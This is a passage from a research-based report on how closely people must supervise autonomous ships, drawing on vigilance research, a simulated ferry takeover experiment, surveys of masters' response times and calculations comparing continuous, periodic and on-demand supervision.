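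| Change | Fewer deaths | Deaths avoided per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo ships under 120 metres become unmanned, with as many accidents as before | 47.4% | 83 |
| All cargo ships become unmanned, with as many accidents as before | 69.5% | 121 |
| All cargo ships keep their crews but have no navigation accidents | 15.7% | 27 |

Navigation accidents made up 44 per cent of accidents but caused only 21 per cent of the deaths. Many of the other deaths happened when ships sank after taking on water, or in fires and explosions. Taking the crews off all cargo ships would therefore save more than four times as many lives as perfect navigation with the crews still aboard.

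The estimate leaves out workplace deaths, such as falls overboard, because the data were not detailed enough. Including them would probably increase the benefit of removing the crew. But de Vos and colleagues assume that unmanned ships would have no more fires, floods or breakdowns than crewed ones, on the grounds that regulators would not accept a more dangerous ship. If this proved wrong, there would be no crew aboard to be hurt, but the extra accidents could harm people on other vessels, the environment and the cargo.

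Moving only the supervisor ashore brings almost none of this benefit. If the coastal cargo ship keeps its engineers and deckhands, they face the same fires and storms as before, with one fewer officer to help them.

### What a centre ashore can offer

An officer who becomes ill or overwhelmed at sea can turn only to the rest of the crew, and many of the grounded coasters in the accident reports had crews of just seven or eight. A centre ashore can bring in another operator, an engineer or an outside specialist. At one centre that Man and Persson visited, a backup operator takes over the rest of the fleet when the first is handling a critical event on one ship. Participants thought this arrangement could become fragile with a larger fleet.

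Extra people help only if the operator calls them soon enough and they can catch up in time. The captain ashore in the MUNIN collision scenario was qualified and available, but he came to the problem late. A captain called to a conventional bridge also needs time to take in the situation, but can look out of the window while the officer explains it.

An operator ashore may also think more clearly in an emergency. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that someone directing the response to the *Charlotte Maersk* fire from a distance would have been under less stress than the crew, although poor information could still have led to poor decisions.

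A remote centre can show more information than a traditional bridge, including infrared images, data from several ships and detailed machinery records. Much of this advantage comes from better equipment, which a bridge could also have. For example, an infrared camera that sends its picture ashore can also send it to a screen on the bridge. The centre's particular advantage is staff with the time and expertise to interpret the information, provided they are not already watching too many ships.

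### Distance, displays and empty ships

Supervisors can have many of the same problems without leaving the ship. The other part of SAFEMASS studied a passenger ship and two cargo ships with qualified operators on board but periods when nobody was on the bridge. *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* (Øie, 2020), which summarizes both parts, describes how the on-call officer might miss an alarm because of engine noise, a flat battery or a portable device left behind. An officer working inside a tank might take too long to reach the bridge, and would then have to understand the situation in the time left. Øie recommends that alarms come earlier when the officer is farther from the bridge.

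Comparing this officer with a remote operator, first with a crew aboard and then without, helps to separate the causes.

| Problem | On-call officer aboard, away from the bridge | Operator ashore, crew aboard | Operator ashore, empty ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly designed or late alarms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supervisor cannot feel the ship's motion | No | Yes, but the crew can report it | Yes |
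| Supervisor has no direct view of the sea | Until he or she reaches the bridge | Yes, but the crew can look | Yes |
| Slow or lost link to the shore | No effect on control | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody to fight a fire or make repairs | No | No | Yes |
| Crew exposed to accidents | Yes | Yes | No |

Dependence on the communications link is the clearest effect of distance itself, since better displays or a larger crew would not make the link faster or more reliable. A supervisor who leaves the ship also loses the feel of its motion and a direct view, but cameras, sensors and people aboard can replace part of what is lost. Poor alarms can occur aboard or ashore. The inability to fight fires and the large reduction in deaths both come from having no one aboard.

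ABS's matrix does not make these distinctions and counts only a function's designated operators. This is partly reasonable for navigation, because an engineer who can restart a pump may not be qualified to steer around a ferry. The same engineer could make a great difference when propulsion is supervised from ashore, but ABS still rates that function High, just as it would with nobody in the engine room.

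## Whether continuous watching keeps a supervisor ready

ABS's Low rating for continuous supervision on board is reasonable if an officer who follows the traffic all night would notice a bad turn as readily in the fourth hour as in the first few minutes. Research on attention gives reason to doubt this, although much of it uses tasks that only loosely resemble a ship's watch.

### How attention fades

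During the Second World War, British aircrews searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by watching a radar screen for small blips. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in the US National Research Council's book *Workload Transition*.

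Mackworth published his laboratory version, the Clock Test, in 1948. For two hours, participants watched a pointer move in steps around a dial and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour and then more slowly. Later researchers found the same decline, called the vigilance decrement, in many other tasks. It is usually complete 20 to 35 minutes into the watch, and at least half of it happens in the first 15 minutes.

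*Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) calls the decline in vigilance one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but says explaining it is still a central problem. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews a long dispute over whether tired watchers become worse at telling signals from normal events or only more reluctant to report a signal.

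Signal detection theory measures separately how well a supervisor can tell faults from normal behaviour and how readily they intervene. Suppose a cargo ship's officer scores how odd each turn looks. In this invented example, normal turns average 0 and faulty turns average 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Sensitivity, written d′, is the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation, so here it is 2. The officer intervenes when a score exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. The officer will miss more faults if the average score for faulty turns falls towards 0, which lowers sensitivity, or if the criterion rises.

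| Officer | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion | Faulty turns caught | Normal turns wrongly questioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| More reluctant to intervene | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2% |
| Less able to tell turns apart | 1.5 | 1 | 69% | 16% |

Klein and Feltmate describe a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, which covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. Sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions, and the average fall between the first and last parts of the watch was about 0.7 times the random variation in the scores. Thomson and colleagues later objected that many participants make almost no false alarms to begin with. Their false alarms can't fall much further, so a growing reluctance to report signals can look like a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate accept that this happens but think dismissing every measured loss goes too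 far.

There is less dispute that watchers become more reluctant to report signals. One explanation is that they overestimate at first how often signals will appear, and report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 review, also describes an argument that motivation and effort play a part. Either explanation is worrying for an autonomous ship. Faulty turns should be far rarer than double steps in the Clock Test, so an officer would have good reason to assume that an odd-looking turn is fine.

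Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Klein and Feltmate describe a later experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced both missed signals and the slowing of responses.

A company that wants continuous supervision should therefore not have one person watch without a break. Two officers could take turns, so that someone is always watching and each gets regular breaks. That would be expensive on a small cargo ship, where the navigation function may be meant to free an officer for other work.

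### Ships give longer warnings than laboratory tests

The laboratory results are probably too pessimistic for ordinary traffic. A double step on Mackworth's clock is over in a moment, but a ferry may stay on the radar for many minutes, so an officer whose attention wanders for a minute can still see it afterwards. According to Klein and Feltmate, the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections decline only when the signal is fleeting.

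An officer who watches continuously may still notice a fault late. Response times lengthen during a watch, and a late response can be as bad as none if the ship is already close to a hazard. Some faults are also visible only briefly. For example, a buoy that appears out of place could reveal that the satellite position is drifting, but it is in view only until the ship passes it.

A ship's officer also faces difficulties that the Clock Test left out. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people detect fewer signals when they don't know when or where to expect them. Klein and Feltmate note that sleep loss can speed up the decline in vigilance, and officers may lose sleep because ships sail through the night.

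The effect of a real bridge's complexity on attention is less clear. In one experiment, watching three displays made the decline begin with the first signal. In others, participants watched 6 to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, but they missed signals throughout. A supervisor whose performance stays steady could therefore still be missing many faults.

People who train with frequent signals later detect more of them, even when signals become rare. Supervisors might therefore benefit from simulator sessions with many more faults than they will meet at sea.

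### When the machine is nearly always right

The vigilance decrement develops within a single watch, but over-reliance can build up over months, and a short break is unlikely to reduce it. If the navigation function has avoided every ferry since the ship entered service, even a well-rested officer may not check its next turn.

Operators give less attention to more reliable automation, which makes them less able to intervene when it fails. In *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025) call this the "automation conundrum", citing work by the human factors researcher Mica Endsley. They reviewed 12 articles on human oversight in safety-critical industries, which is too small a sample to show how large the effect is.

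Checking less is partly a sensible response to a reliable machine. If the function handles 9,999 of 10,000 encounters correctly, an officer who checks every one will nearly always find nothing wrong. But the officer is there for the one it mishandles, and can't know in advance which one that will be.

Frizell and Weir (2024) go further in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, advising warship designers to avoid Level 3 of a scale they adapted from one for self-driving cars. At Level 3, the machine is in control, but a person must monitor it and be ready to step in. They argue that the machine is likely to fail suddenly and in the most complex situations, when the person is least able to take over. If a car relies on this arrangement for long drives, the driver is probably not the safeguard that its makers claim.

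If they are right, the continuous watching that ABS rates best is one of the worst ways to use a person. For cars, they prefer Level 4, in which the car drives unmonitored within set limits and formally hands over control as it approaches them. For the cargo ship, the equivalent might be a planned handover before the harbour, with time for the officer to study the traffic.

Frizell and Weir's paper is an opinion based on general knowledge of human factors, and it does not measure how often human monitors fail. The planned handover depends on the machine detecting that it is near its limits, so it offers no protection against a silent failure. For warships, they regard even Level 4 as potentially dangerous, because battle damage could force a handover at short notice.

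### Losing touch with the ship

An officer may watch the screens carefully and still be poorly prepared to steer. Porathe traces this concern to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation". Operators lose skills they no longer use, lose track of what the system is doing, and are surprised by its behaviour. As the machine improves, they get less practice, yet the situations left for them become harder.

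On a conventional bridge, an officer who plans a turn near a ferry considers the ferry's speed, the depth of the water and what to do if the ferry turns too. An officer who watches the navigation function make the same turn can skip this reasoning. If the turn goes well, nothing reveals the gap in the officer's understanding until the function fails.

Watching continuously should still help with the immediate situation. Porathe estimates that a bridge officer who has followed events could be ready to intervene within seconds, whereas a remote operator who has been busy with another ship would more likely need minutes. Saghafian and colleagues cite supporting research on cars, which found that people often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before they take over.

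Watching does much less to preserve the skill of steering. Porathe doubts that remote operators who have lost this skill could control a ship entirely by hand. He suggests that they set a heading and speed and leave the rest to the ship. Companies could also have supervisors steer regularly, at sea or in a simulator, so that they don't have to steer in an emergency after months without practice.

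### An experiment with ferry supervisors

The most relevant experiment comes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) tested 32 people as supervisors of simulated autonomous ferries. Half were licensed navigators and half regularly played computer games. Each participant had to intervene twice, first when the automation detected a problem and handed over control, and then when they had to detect the problem themselves.

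*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) describes the set-up and analyses the collision data. The simulator reproduced milliAmpere2, an 8.4-metre passenger ferry built to cross a 100-metre canal. Participants watched a map of the canal, a close-up of the traffic around each ferry, and a main view for steering. They took over by pressing a button and steered with a joystick.

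In the test scenario, the ferry detected an approaching boat and stopped to let it pass. Stopping left the ferry in the path of a second boat, which would hit it unless the participant acted. Some trials showed a warning on the screen, and the rest were silent failures, with no warning.

The simulator recorded positions, speeds and controls five times a second. From these records, Cheng and colleagues calculated how quickly participants took over, how close the boats were at that moment, and how close they came afterwards. They also asked participants in interviews whether they had noticed the danger and had a plan for avoiding it.

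The experiment varied five factors. The last column gives the p-value for each factor's effect on how long participants took to take over. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the factor had no effect. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Factor | Conditions compared | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Skillset | Navigators or gamers | 0.99 |
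| Monitoring time before the danger | 5 or 30 minutes | 0.16 |
| Ferries supervised | One ferry and fewer than ten other boats, or three ferries and fifteen boats | 0.04 |
| Available time | 20 or 60 seconds | Below 0.0001 |
| Decision support | Warning or no warning | 0.007 |

P-values do not show how large an effect is. The share of participants who took over before a collision gives a better idea.

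| Available time | One ferry, warning | One ferry, no warning | Three ferries, warning | Three ferries, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 100% | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| 60 seconds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Everyone given 60 seconds took over in time. With 20 seconds, the result depended heavily on the other conditions, and nobody supervising three ferries without a warning took over in time. Averaged over the other conditions in the table, 31 per cent were too late with three ferries and 6 per cent with one. The corresponding averages were also 31 per cent without a warning and 6 per cent with a warning.

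Participants who took over in time did not always have the situation under control. Cheng and colleagues counted a takeover as adequate only if each boat was still farther from the ferry than the combined length of the two vessels, about 15 metres. They estimate a 69 per cent chance of an adequate takeover with 60 seconds and 20 per cent with 20 seconds. In three sessions, a collision happened after the participant had taken over.

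#### Did waiting longer make supervisors worse?

Veitch and colleagues found that participants who monitored for 30 minutes were more bored than those who monitored for five, but that the longer monitoring had only minor effects on performance. Cheng and colleagues found that monitoring time did not significantly affect how quickly people took over, but did significantly affect how close the boats were at takeover, whether participants had a plan, and how close the boats came afterwards.

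Cheng and colleagues suggest that boredom weakens perception and situation awareness, but their figures for how close the boats came after takeover don't clearly support this. With 20 seconds available, none of those who had waited five minutes kept a safe distance from both boats, compared with half of those who had waited 30 minutes. With 60 seconds, the shares were 25 and 33 per cent. Each figure comes from only a few people and excludes those who had already collided. The results are hardly evidence that boredom helps, but they give no reason to think the longer wait did much harm.

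Thirty minutes is an eighth of a four-hour watch, but it is long enough for most of the decline seen in laboratory tests to appear, so a large effect of that kind might have shown up. The ferry task may have been more engaging than the Clock Test, and two boats closing on a ferry are easier to see than the Clock Test's double step. With only 32 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate decline.

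The experiment provides little evidence about over-reliance or loss of skill. Participants knew they were in a test, and before they had to detect a problem themselves, the first intervention had shown them that the ferry could need help. An officer on a working ship might go months without seeing a failure. The experiment also did not include the fatigue of a night watch after several nights of poor sleep.

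Licensed navigators performed about as well as gamers in this task, perhaps because steering a small ferry in a simulator suits gamers unusually well. Saghafian and colleagues cite an earlier study of remote ship monitoring in which experienced operators did better at high-stakes oversight.

#### What the experiment shows about frequency

Every participant had to watch throughout, so the experiment cannot show whether continuous supervision is better than periodic or on-demand supervision. It does show that continuous watchers can catch failures that trigger no alarm, when on-demand supervisors would have no reason to look. With one ferry and no warning, three-quarters took over within 20 seconds and all did within 60.

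The three-ferry trials come closest to testing less frequent attention. Participants could put only one ferry at a time in the main view, so they divided their attention among the ferries even though they never stopped watching. But the trials with more ferries also had more traffic, so the poorer results could come from divided attention, heavier traffic or both.

### Watchkeepers on crewed ships

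Officers on conventional ships already spend long periods watching an autopilot follow a planned route. Captain Andy Moll of the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch used the phrase "boredom induced accidents" at a navigation conference in 2015, according to Porathe (2017). In 2011 an IMO sub-committee decided that the navigator should stay in the loop as "a navigating navigator", who does the navigation instead of only monitoring it.

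Distraction and poor lookout were behind many of the accidents that Wróbel and colleagues re-examined, so having an officer responsible for the watch does not guarantee that anyone is watching. Because accident reports seldom cover the problems that officers correct, they can't show how often continuous watching fails.

Continuous watching may also be harder on an autonomous ship than on present-day bridges. Porathe notes that automation already does much of the work of avoiding the ground, while officers still avoid other ships themselves. In busy water, avoiding other ships can occupy them almost completely. The cargo ship's navigation function would take over that work too, so the officer would have less to do where a failure is most dangerous.

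#### The alarm that checks whether the officer is awake

Many merchant ships carry a bridge watch alarm. The officer must reset it every few minutes, for example by pressing a button, or it sounds on the bridge and then alerts someone elsewhere on the ship. The alarm is useful when an officer is alone on watch at night and might otherwise sleep until the ship runs aground.

Even with the alarm, an officer who falls asleep just after a reset can go unnoticed for the whole interval. If the interval is ten minutes, the cargo ship travels two miles at 12 knots before the alarm sounds, which is the full distance to the anchored barge.

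A reset shows only that the officer is awake enough to press a button. An officer can do that from habit while reading a message, without looking at the radar, let alone comparing it with the view outside. The company's records would still show a perfect watch.

#### The blackout on the *Viking Sky*

People can also respond to every alarm without understanding what the alarms mean. On the morning of 23 March 2019, the diesel generators of the cruise ship *Viking Sky* gave 18 alarms for low lubricating oil. The crew in the engine control room acknowledged them, each alarm cleared within seconds, and the ship continued along the Norwegian coast into a storm. That afternoon the generators shut down automatically to prevent damage, and the ship lost all propulsion with 1,373 people on board.

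The ship drifted to within about a ship's length of grounding before the engine crew restored power, roughly half an hour later. Porathe pieced the events together from an interim investigation report, other official material and news coverage. He thinks the crew probably did not realise the warnings could lead to a sudden shutdown, and he argues that the system should have let them delay the shutdown until the ship reached sheltered water.

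Watching the alarm panel more closely might not have helped, since the crew had already responded to the alarms. They needed to understand what the automation would do next and have a way to stop it. But once the power failed, the ship's safety depended on having people there who could restart the generators.

### An imperfect watcher may still be the only one

Despite this evidence, a bored officer may still be better than no officer on the bridge. If the navigation function steers towards a fishing boat and no alarm sounds, an officer already on the bridge might look up in time. Poor vigilance reduces the advantage of continuous supervision over on-demand supervision, but doesn't reverse it unless having to watch also makes the officer less fit to respond.

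*An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* describes a family of theories in which long periods of watching are themselves stressful and demanding. If so, an officer who has watched a quiet screen for four hours might respond to an alarm more slowly than one who has been doing varied work nearby. The NTNU experiment did not test this, because it had no on-call group.

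The comparison is closer when the equipment also differs. Suppose that a fleet with ordinary equipment has ten dangerous silent failures over its lifetime, and that the stricter equipment ABS requires when the officer is on call would cut that to five. The on-call officers catch none of these five, so continuous watchers with ordinary equipment must catch at least five of their ten to do as well.

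| Silent failures that continuous watchers catch | Failures missed: continuous watch, ordinary equipment | Failures missed: on-call officer, stricter equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 of 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 of 10 | 7 | 5 |

The halving is only an assumption, but the example shows why it matters how well people watch. In the NTNU experiment, participants caught anywhere from none to all of the silent failures in time, depending on the number of ferries and the time available. The Low rating may well be right for one officer watching one ship in open water, but the case for it is much weaker when someone must watch several ships in a busy channel, even if the company can truthfully call the supervision continuous.

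A supervision code records what the company requires of the officer. To check whether the officer is paying attention, the company could occasionally insert a harmless fault into a simulated display, such as a position that drifts away from the radar picture, and record whether and how soon the officer reports it. The test would have to leave the ship's real controls and navigation data untouched. It would also give the officer more frequent signals and feedback on performance, both of which help people stay vigilant.

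## What periodic and on-demand supervision can catch in time

Periodic and on-demand supervision spare people a long, uneventful watch. But when the navigation function fails, the supervisor starts late and has to notice the failure, understand the situation and act while the ship keeps moving.

### From the alarm to the turn

Suppose the officer on the coastal cargo ship is on call and eating in the mess when the function raises an alarm about a ship ahead. The times below are invented to illustrate how the available time is used.

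| Stage | What happens | Illustrative time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the call | The officer hears the alarm and recognises it | 10 seconds |
| Reaching the station | The officer climbs two decks to the bridge | 60 seconds |
| Regaining situation awareness | The officer finds the other ship, works out its course and checks the water on both sides | 90 seconds |
| Deciding | The officer chooses a turn to starboard | 15 seconds |
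| Acting | The officer overrides the function and puts the rudder over | 5 seconds |
| The ship's own response | The ship turns and clears the other ship's path | 4 minutes |

The officer needs three minutes and the ship another four, so the alarm has to sound at least seven minutes before the collision. Subtracting the ship's four minutes from the time between the alarm and the collision gives the available time, which must be longer than the officer's response time.

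Someone watching continuously skips most of the first three stages, and an officer who finds the problem during a routine check skips the first two. An operator ashore doesn't have to climb stairs to the bridge, but may take longer to understand the situation without a direct view from the ship.

Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, put the condition in maritime terms:

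response deadline > maximum response time

The response deadline is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe without help. The maximum response time is the longest an operator needs to reach the controls, gain situation awareness and be ready to act. Both are worst-case values, so an average response time can't be used in place of the maximum.

The period in the definition ends when the operator is ready to act, so it leaves out the time the ship takes to respond. The deadline must therefore be the last moment when a turn would still avoid a collision. If a company set it at the moment of impact, an officer could meet the condition and still hit the other ship.

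A ship's functions can also have different deadlines in the same situation, and the shortest one determines how soon someone must respond. If the cargo ship could navigate alone for another twenty minutes but its engine would overheat in five, whoever is on call for the engine has five minutes to act.

On-demand supervision also requires automation that can calculate when it will need an operator. Rødseth and colleagues distinguish a system that can operate alone for a while, but cannot calculate how long, from one that can calculate the time and raise the alarm early enough for the operator to respond. With the less capable system, the operator has to stay nearby and judge when it is safe to step away. The ABS code shows that a supervisor is on call, but not whether the function can make this calculation.

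*A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* (Rødseth and Wennersberg, 2023) treats the supervisor's location as important only because it changes the maximum response time. Two of ABS's risk factors, location and frequency, would then combine into one measure, the maximum response time in minutes. By that measure, an operator ashore beside the controls could be a better safeguard than an officer asleep on board, which is the opposite of ABS's ordering. However, the measure is meaningful only while the data link works.

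### How long mariners say they need

Conventional ships already have a kind of on-demand supervisor. The master sleeps, eats or does paperwork while a junior officer keeps the watch, and comes to the bridge when the officer phones. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), used this arrangement as a stand-in for an autonomous ship because, from the master's point of view, the ship runs itself until that call.

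In an online survey of 47 master mariners, 38 had been called to the bridge in an emergency, about 11 times each on average. The masters said that reaching the bridge and understanding the situation well enough to make decisions took them an average of 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. Some reported needing up to 10 minutes in an emergency and 30 for a routine call. More experienced masters did not report shorter times.

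The masters also recalled their most recent and most stressful emergencies. In the most recent, they took 3.2 minutes on average and had 10.3 minutes available. In the most stressful, they took 3.1 minutes and had 8.1. On average, they had at least five minutes to spare, though the ship's own response may have used up much of that.

These figures are the best available for merchant ships, but they are uncertain. They rely on memory and come from a small sample that Wróbel and colleagues call unrepresentative. Masters whose ships were lost may be less likely to answer such a survey. It is also unclear whether the times include the walk to the bridge, because the survey question included it but the discussion of the results treats it as extra. If it is extra, the real response times are longer.

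Unlike these masters, an on-call supervisor of an autonomous ship would also have no colleague on the bridge to explain the problem and handle the ship in the meantime. In the most stressful emergencies, 27 of 37 masters rated the officer's handover as effective, but only 18 rated the bridge alarms as effective, and 11 found the alarms no help at all.

Masters most often named collision avoidance as the most stressful reason for a call from their officers, although they must have handled many such encounters before. Wróbel and colleagues suspect that the officers had called too late. A navigation function that overestimates what it can handle would also call too late.

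For remote operators, Rødseth and Wennersberg think it very likely that less than a minute is enough. Their opinion draws partly on experiments with car drivers and assumes a control room like MUNIN's. It is more optimistic than Porathe's estimate of minutes for an operator who has been busy with another ship. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites first experiments on highly automated inland vessels, in which takeovers could be expected to take more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios.

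| Person | Time to get ready | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Master called in an emergency | About 3 minutes on average, up to 10 | Survey by Wróbel and colleagues |
| Master called for a routine matter | About 6 minutes on average, up to 30 | The same survey |
| Crew member awake but doing other work | About 1 minute | Rough figure from Rødseth and colleagues |
| Crew member asleep | About 20 minutes | Rough figure from Rødseth and colleagues |
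| Remote operator near the controls | Under 1 minute | Opinion of Rødseth and Wennersberg |
| Operator of an automated inland vessel | More than 20 seconds | Experiments cited by Christensen and colleagues |

The shorter times mostly apply to someone close to the controls. Nobody has yet measured how long an on-call officer takes to understand a real encounter at sea. Until someone does, a company would be wise to plan for several minutes, or longer if the officer may be asleep.

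### What research on cars can and cannot offer

Researchers have measured takeovers far more often in cars than on ships. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to take over. It defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious use of the steering wheel or brake. One analysis it describes covered 520 cases and found an average of 2.72 seconds, although the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

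The number of seconds a driver needs to take control does not apply to ships. A driver is already in the seat, can see most of the relevant traffic by looking up, and has a vehicle that responds at once. A cargo ship's officer may have to climb to the bridge and work out where several ships will be in ten minutes. After the officer first moves the rudder, the ship still needs a long time to turn out of danger.

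Liang and colleagues propose setting the warning time by predicting how long the driver will need to take over in the given situation, then adding a buffer. They warn against relying on the average alone because a minority of drivers take much longer. For a ship, the prediction might depend on whether the officer is awake, how far away the officer is and how many other vessels are nearby.

They also found that warnings can come too early. Outcomes improve as the warning time rises above what the driver needs, but worsen when it is unnecessarily long, and a driver who sees no danger may take an early request for a false alarm. Similarly, an alarm for every ship at twelve miles would give the officer plenty of time, but most of those ships would pass safely, and the officer might stop hurrying to the bridge.

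### A silent failure between two checks

A simple calculation shows how much the interval between checks matters. All the numbers are illustrative.

The cargo ship and another ship are 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 30 knots, so they will collide in 12 minutes. Avoidance must begin 4 minutes before impact, which leaves 8 minutes to notice the danger. The navigation function has not detected the other ship, so it raises no alarm, but anyone who looks at the radar will see it.

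The supervisor checks every T minutes and needs r minutes to respond. To be in time, a check must fall within the first 8 − r minutes. If the danger is equally likely to arise at any point between two checks, then:

chance of a timely check = (8 − r) ÷ T, up to a maximum of 1

With a check every 30 minutes and a response time of 3 minutes, the chance of catching a problem in time is (8 − 3) ÷ 30, or 17 per cent. If the response takes 8 minutes or more, the chance is zero.

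| Time between checks | Response takes 1 minute | Response takes 3 minutes | Response takes 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| 10 minutes | 70% | 50% | 20% |
| 15 minutes | 47% | 33% | 13% |
| 30 minutes | 23% | 17% | 7% |
| 60 minutes | 12% | 8% | 3% |

If a response takes three minutes, the officer would have to check every five minutes to be sure of catching a problem soon enough, which would leave little time for other work.

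The calculation is too optimistic in assuming that the officer never misses a check and always recognises the danger. If the officer recognises it only four times out of five, the 17 per cent falls to 13. Other assumptions are too pessimistic. The calculation assumes that both ships hold their course and speed, but the other ship might turn. It also assumes that the officer checks only every half-hour, but a sensible officer who sees a ship approaching from fifteen miles away will look again sooner.

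The biggest assumption is that the trouble becomes visible only 12 minutes before the collision. Many silent failures develop more slowly. Suppose the satellite position begins to drift an hour before the ship has to turn away from a shoal, and the mismatch with the radar is visible throughout. An officer who checks every half-hour will have at least one chance to notice it in time. Periodic supervision can be good at catching slow failures but poor at catching fast ones, so the interval a company chooses determines which failures it risks missing.

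### When an alarm sounds, and when none does

On-demand supervision would work well in the same encounter if the function detected the other ship at 6 miles but couldn't decide what to do. The alarm would sound at once, the officer would need 3 of the 8 available minutes to respond, and the ship would turn in time. If the function missed the other ship, no alarm would sound and the officer would stay in the mess, however quickly he or she could have responded.

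Slow responses also affect the two arrangements differently. Suppose that half of the officer's responses take 1 minute and half take 5. With half-hourly checks, the chance of responding in time still averages 17 per cent, the same as if every response took 3 minutes. An on-call officer who hears the alarm always responds within the 8 minutes available. But if the response takes 10 minutes, as the slowest masters in the survey said it could, the on-call officer is too late. On-demand supervision therefore has to be planned around the slowest plausible response.

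Periodic and on-demand supervision are easy to combine, because an officer who makes regular checks can also answer alarms. In a hypothetical set of 100 dangerous failures, 90 raise an alarm and 10 are silent, and each leaves the same 8 minutes to respond.

| Arrangement | Failures caught in time |
|---|---|
| On call only | 90 |
| On call, with checks every 30 minutes | About 92 |
| On call, with checks every 10 minutes | 95 |
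| On call only, with better detectors that leave 5 silent failures | 95 |

The half-hourly checks add so little here that ABS's equal rating of periodic and on-demand supervision looks reasonable. The rating looks much less reasonable when the silent failures are slow, since the same checks could then catch nearly all of them. The table also shows that detectors that halve the number of silent failures help as much as an officer who looks every ten minutes, provided that the detectors do not fail along with the navigation function.

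### Buying time with a fallback state

A ship can also give the operator more time to respond. Rødseth and colleagues describe a navigation system that signals the operator to take over when traffic becomes too dense and keeps steering in the meantime. If the operator doesn't respond by the deadline, the ship stops and holds its position until the operator takes control.

The time this gains depends on the hazard. If the cargo ship can hold its position two miles short of the anchored barge, the officer can take as long as necessary. Another moving ship would keep approaching, so the officer's time would still be limited. In the head-on encounter, suppose the cargo ship accounted for 12 knots of the 30-knot closing speed and could stop immediately. The closing speed would fall to 18 knots, and the collision would be 20 minutes away instead of 12. With 4 minutes still set aside for avoidance,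 the officer would have 16 minutes instead of 8, which is enough even for a 10-minute response.

Real ships take time to stop, and a stopped ship may need more than 4 minutes to get out of the way. Stopping can also create a new danger, as it did in the Norwegian ferry experiment. Rødseth and Wennersberg therefore avoid the common term "minimum risk condition" and ask only that a fallback state not carry an intolerable risk.

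Christensen and colleagues have built a system for the interval between the alarm and the takeover, for cases where the right action depends on what an object means. Radar, for example, can measure the distance to a small boat but cannot show that the boat's flag means divers are in the water. A fast monitor looks for camera images that differ from normal experience. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, then either selects one short, cautious path from several that the software has already checked or holds the vessel in place. The operator can override the system at once with a joystick.

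In tests on 40 harbour scenes, path-choosing models that answered in under ten seconds kept most of the scene understanding of slower ones. When there was a fire nearby, the system moved the vessel farther from the fire than simple rules based on distance and direction did. In a trial on the water, the whole chain worked, from alarm to human takeover. Ten seconds is short compared with a master's three minutes, but a vessel moving at 5 knots covers about 26 metres in ten seconds.

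Such a monitor could turn some silent failures into alarms, which is what on-demand supervision most needs. It can't warn of a danger that the camera doesn't show or that the monitor wrongly classifies as normal.

### The unattended engine room

Shipping has used on-demand supervision in engine rooms for decades. On many ships the engine room is empty at night, and an alarm in the cabin wakes the duty engineer if something goes wrong. Such an engine room is formally called a periodically unattended machinery space.

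The practice of leaving engine rooms unattended spread in the 1960s, when owners were struggling to recruit and keep engineers. *Unattended Machinery Spaces in Ships*, an early paper by Gray, a surveyor at the classification society Lloyd's Register, describes ships whose engineers worked an eight-hour day and left the engine room empty from perhaps four in the afternoon until six in the morning, with one engineer on call. People normally went back to the engine room in narrow waters and in fog, so owners did not rely on on-demand supervision when there would be least time to respond.

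Owners worried most about fire. Gray says engine-room fires develop in seconds rather than hours, because there is plenty of air and often fuel under pressure. IMO's *Recommendation on Safety Measures for Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces of Cargo Ships* (1971) specified extra protection against fire and flooding in particular.

SOLAS now requires a ship with an unattended engine room to be as safe as one with a manned engine room in all sailing conditions, including manoeuvring. National rules fill in the details. Justice Canada's *Remote Control and Monitoring Systems in Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces* deals carefully with response time.

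| Canadian safeguard | How it helps |
|---|---|
| An alarm always reaches at least one engineer's cabin, and spreads to the other cabins and public rooms if nobody attends to it within a set time | Somebody notices sooner |
| The bridge gets an alarm for anything that needs the watch officer's attention | A person who is already awake can act |
| Machinery in immediate danger shuts down by itself, and on larger ships a standby generator starts if the running one fails | The first response needs nobody |
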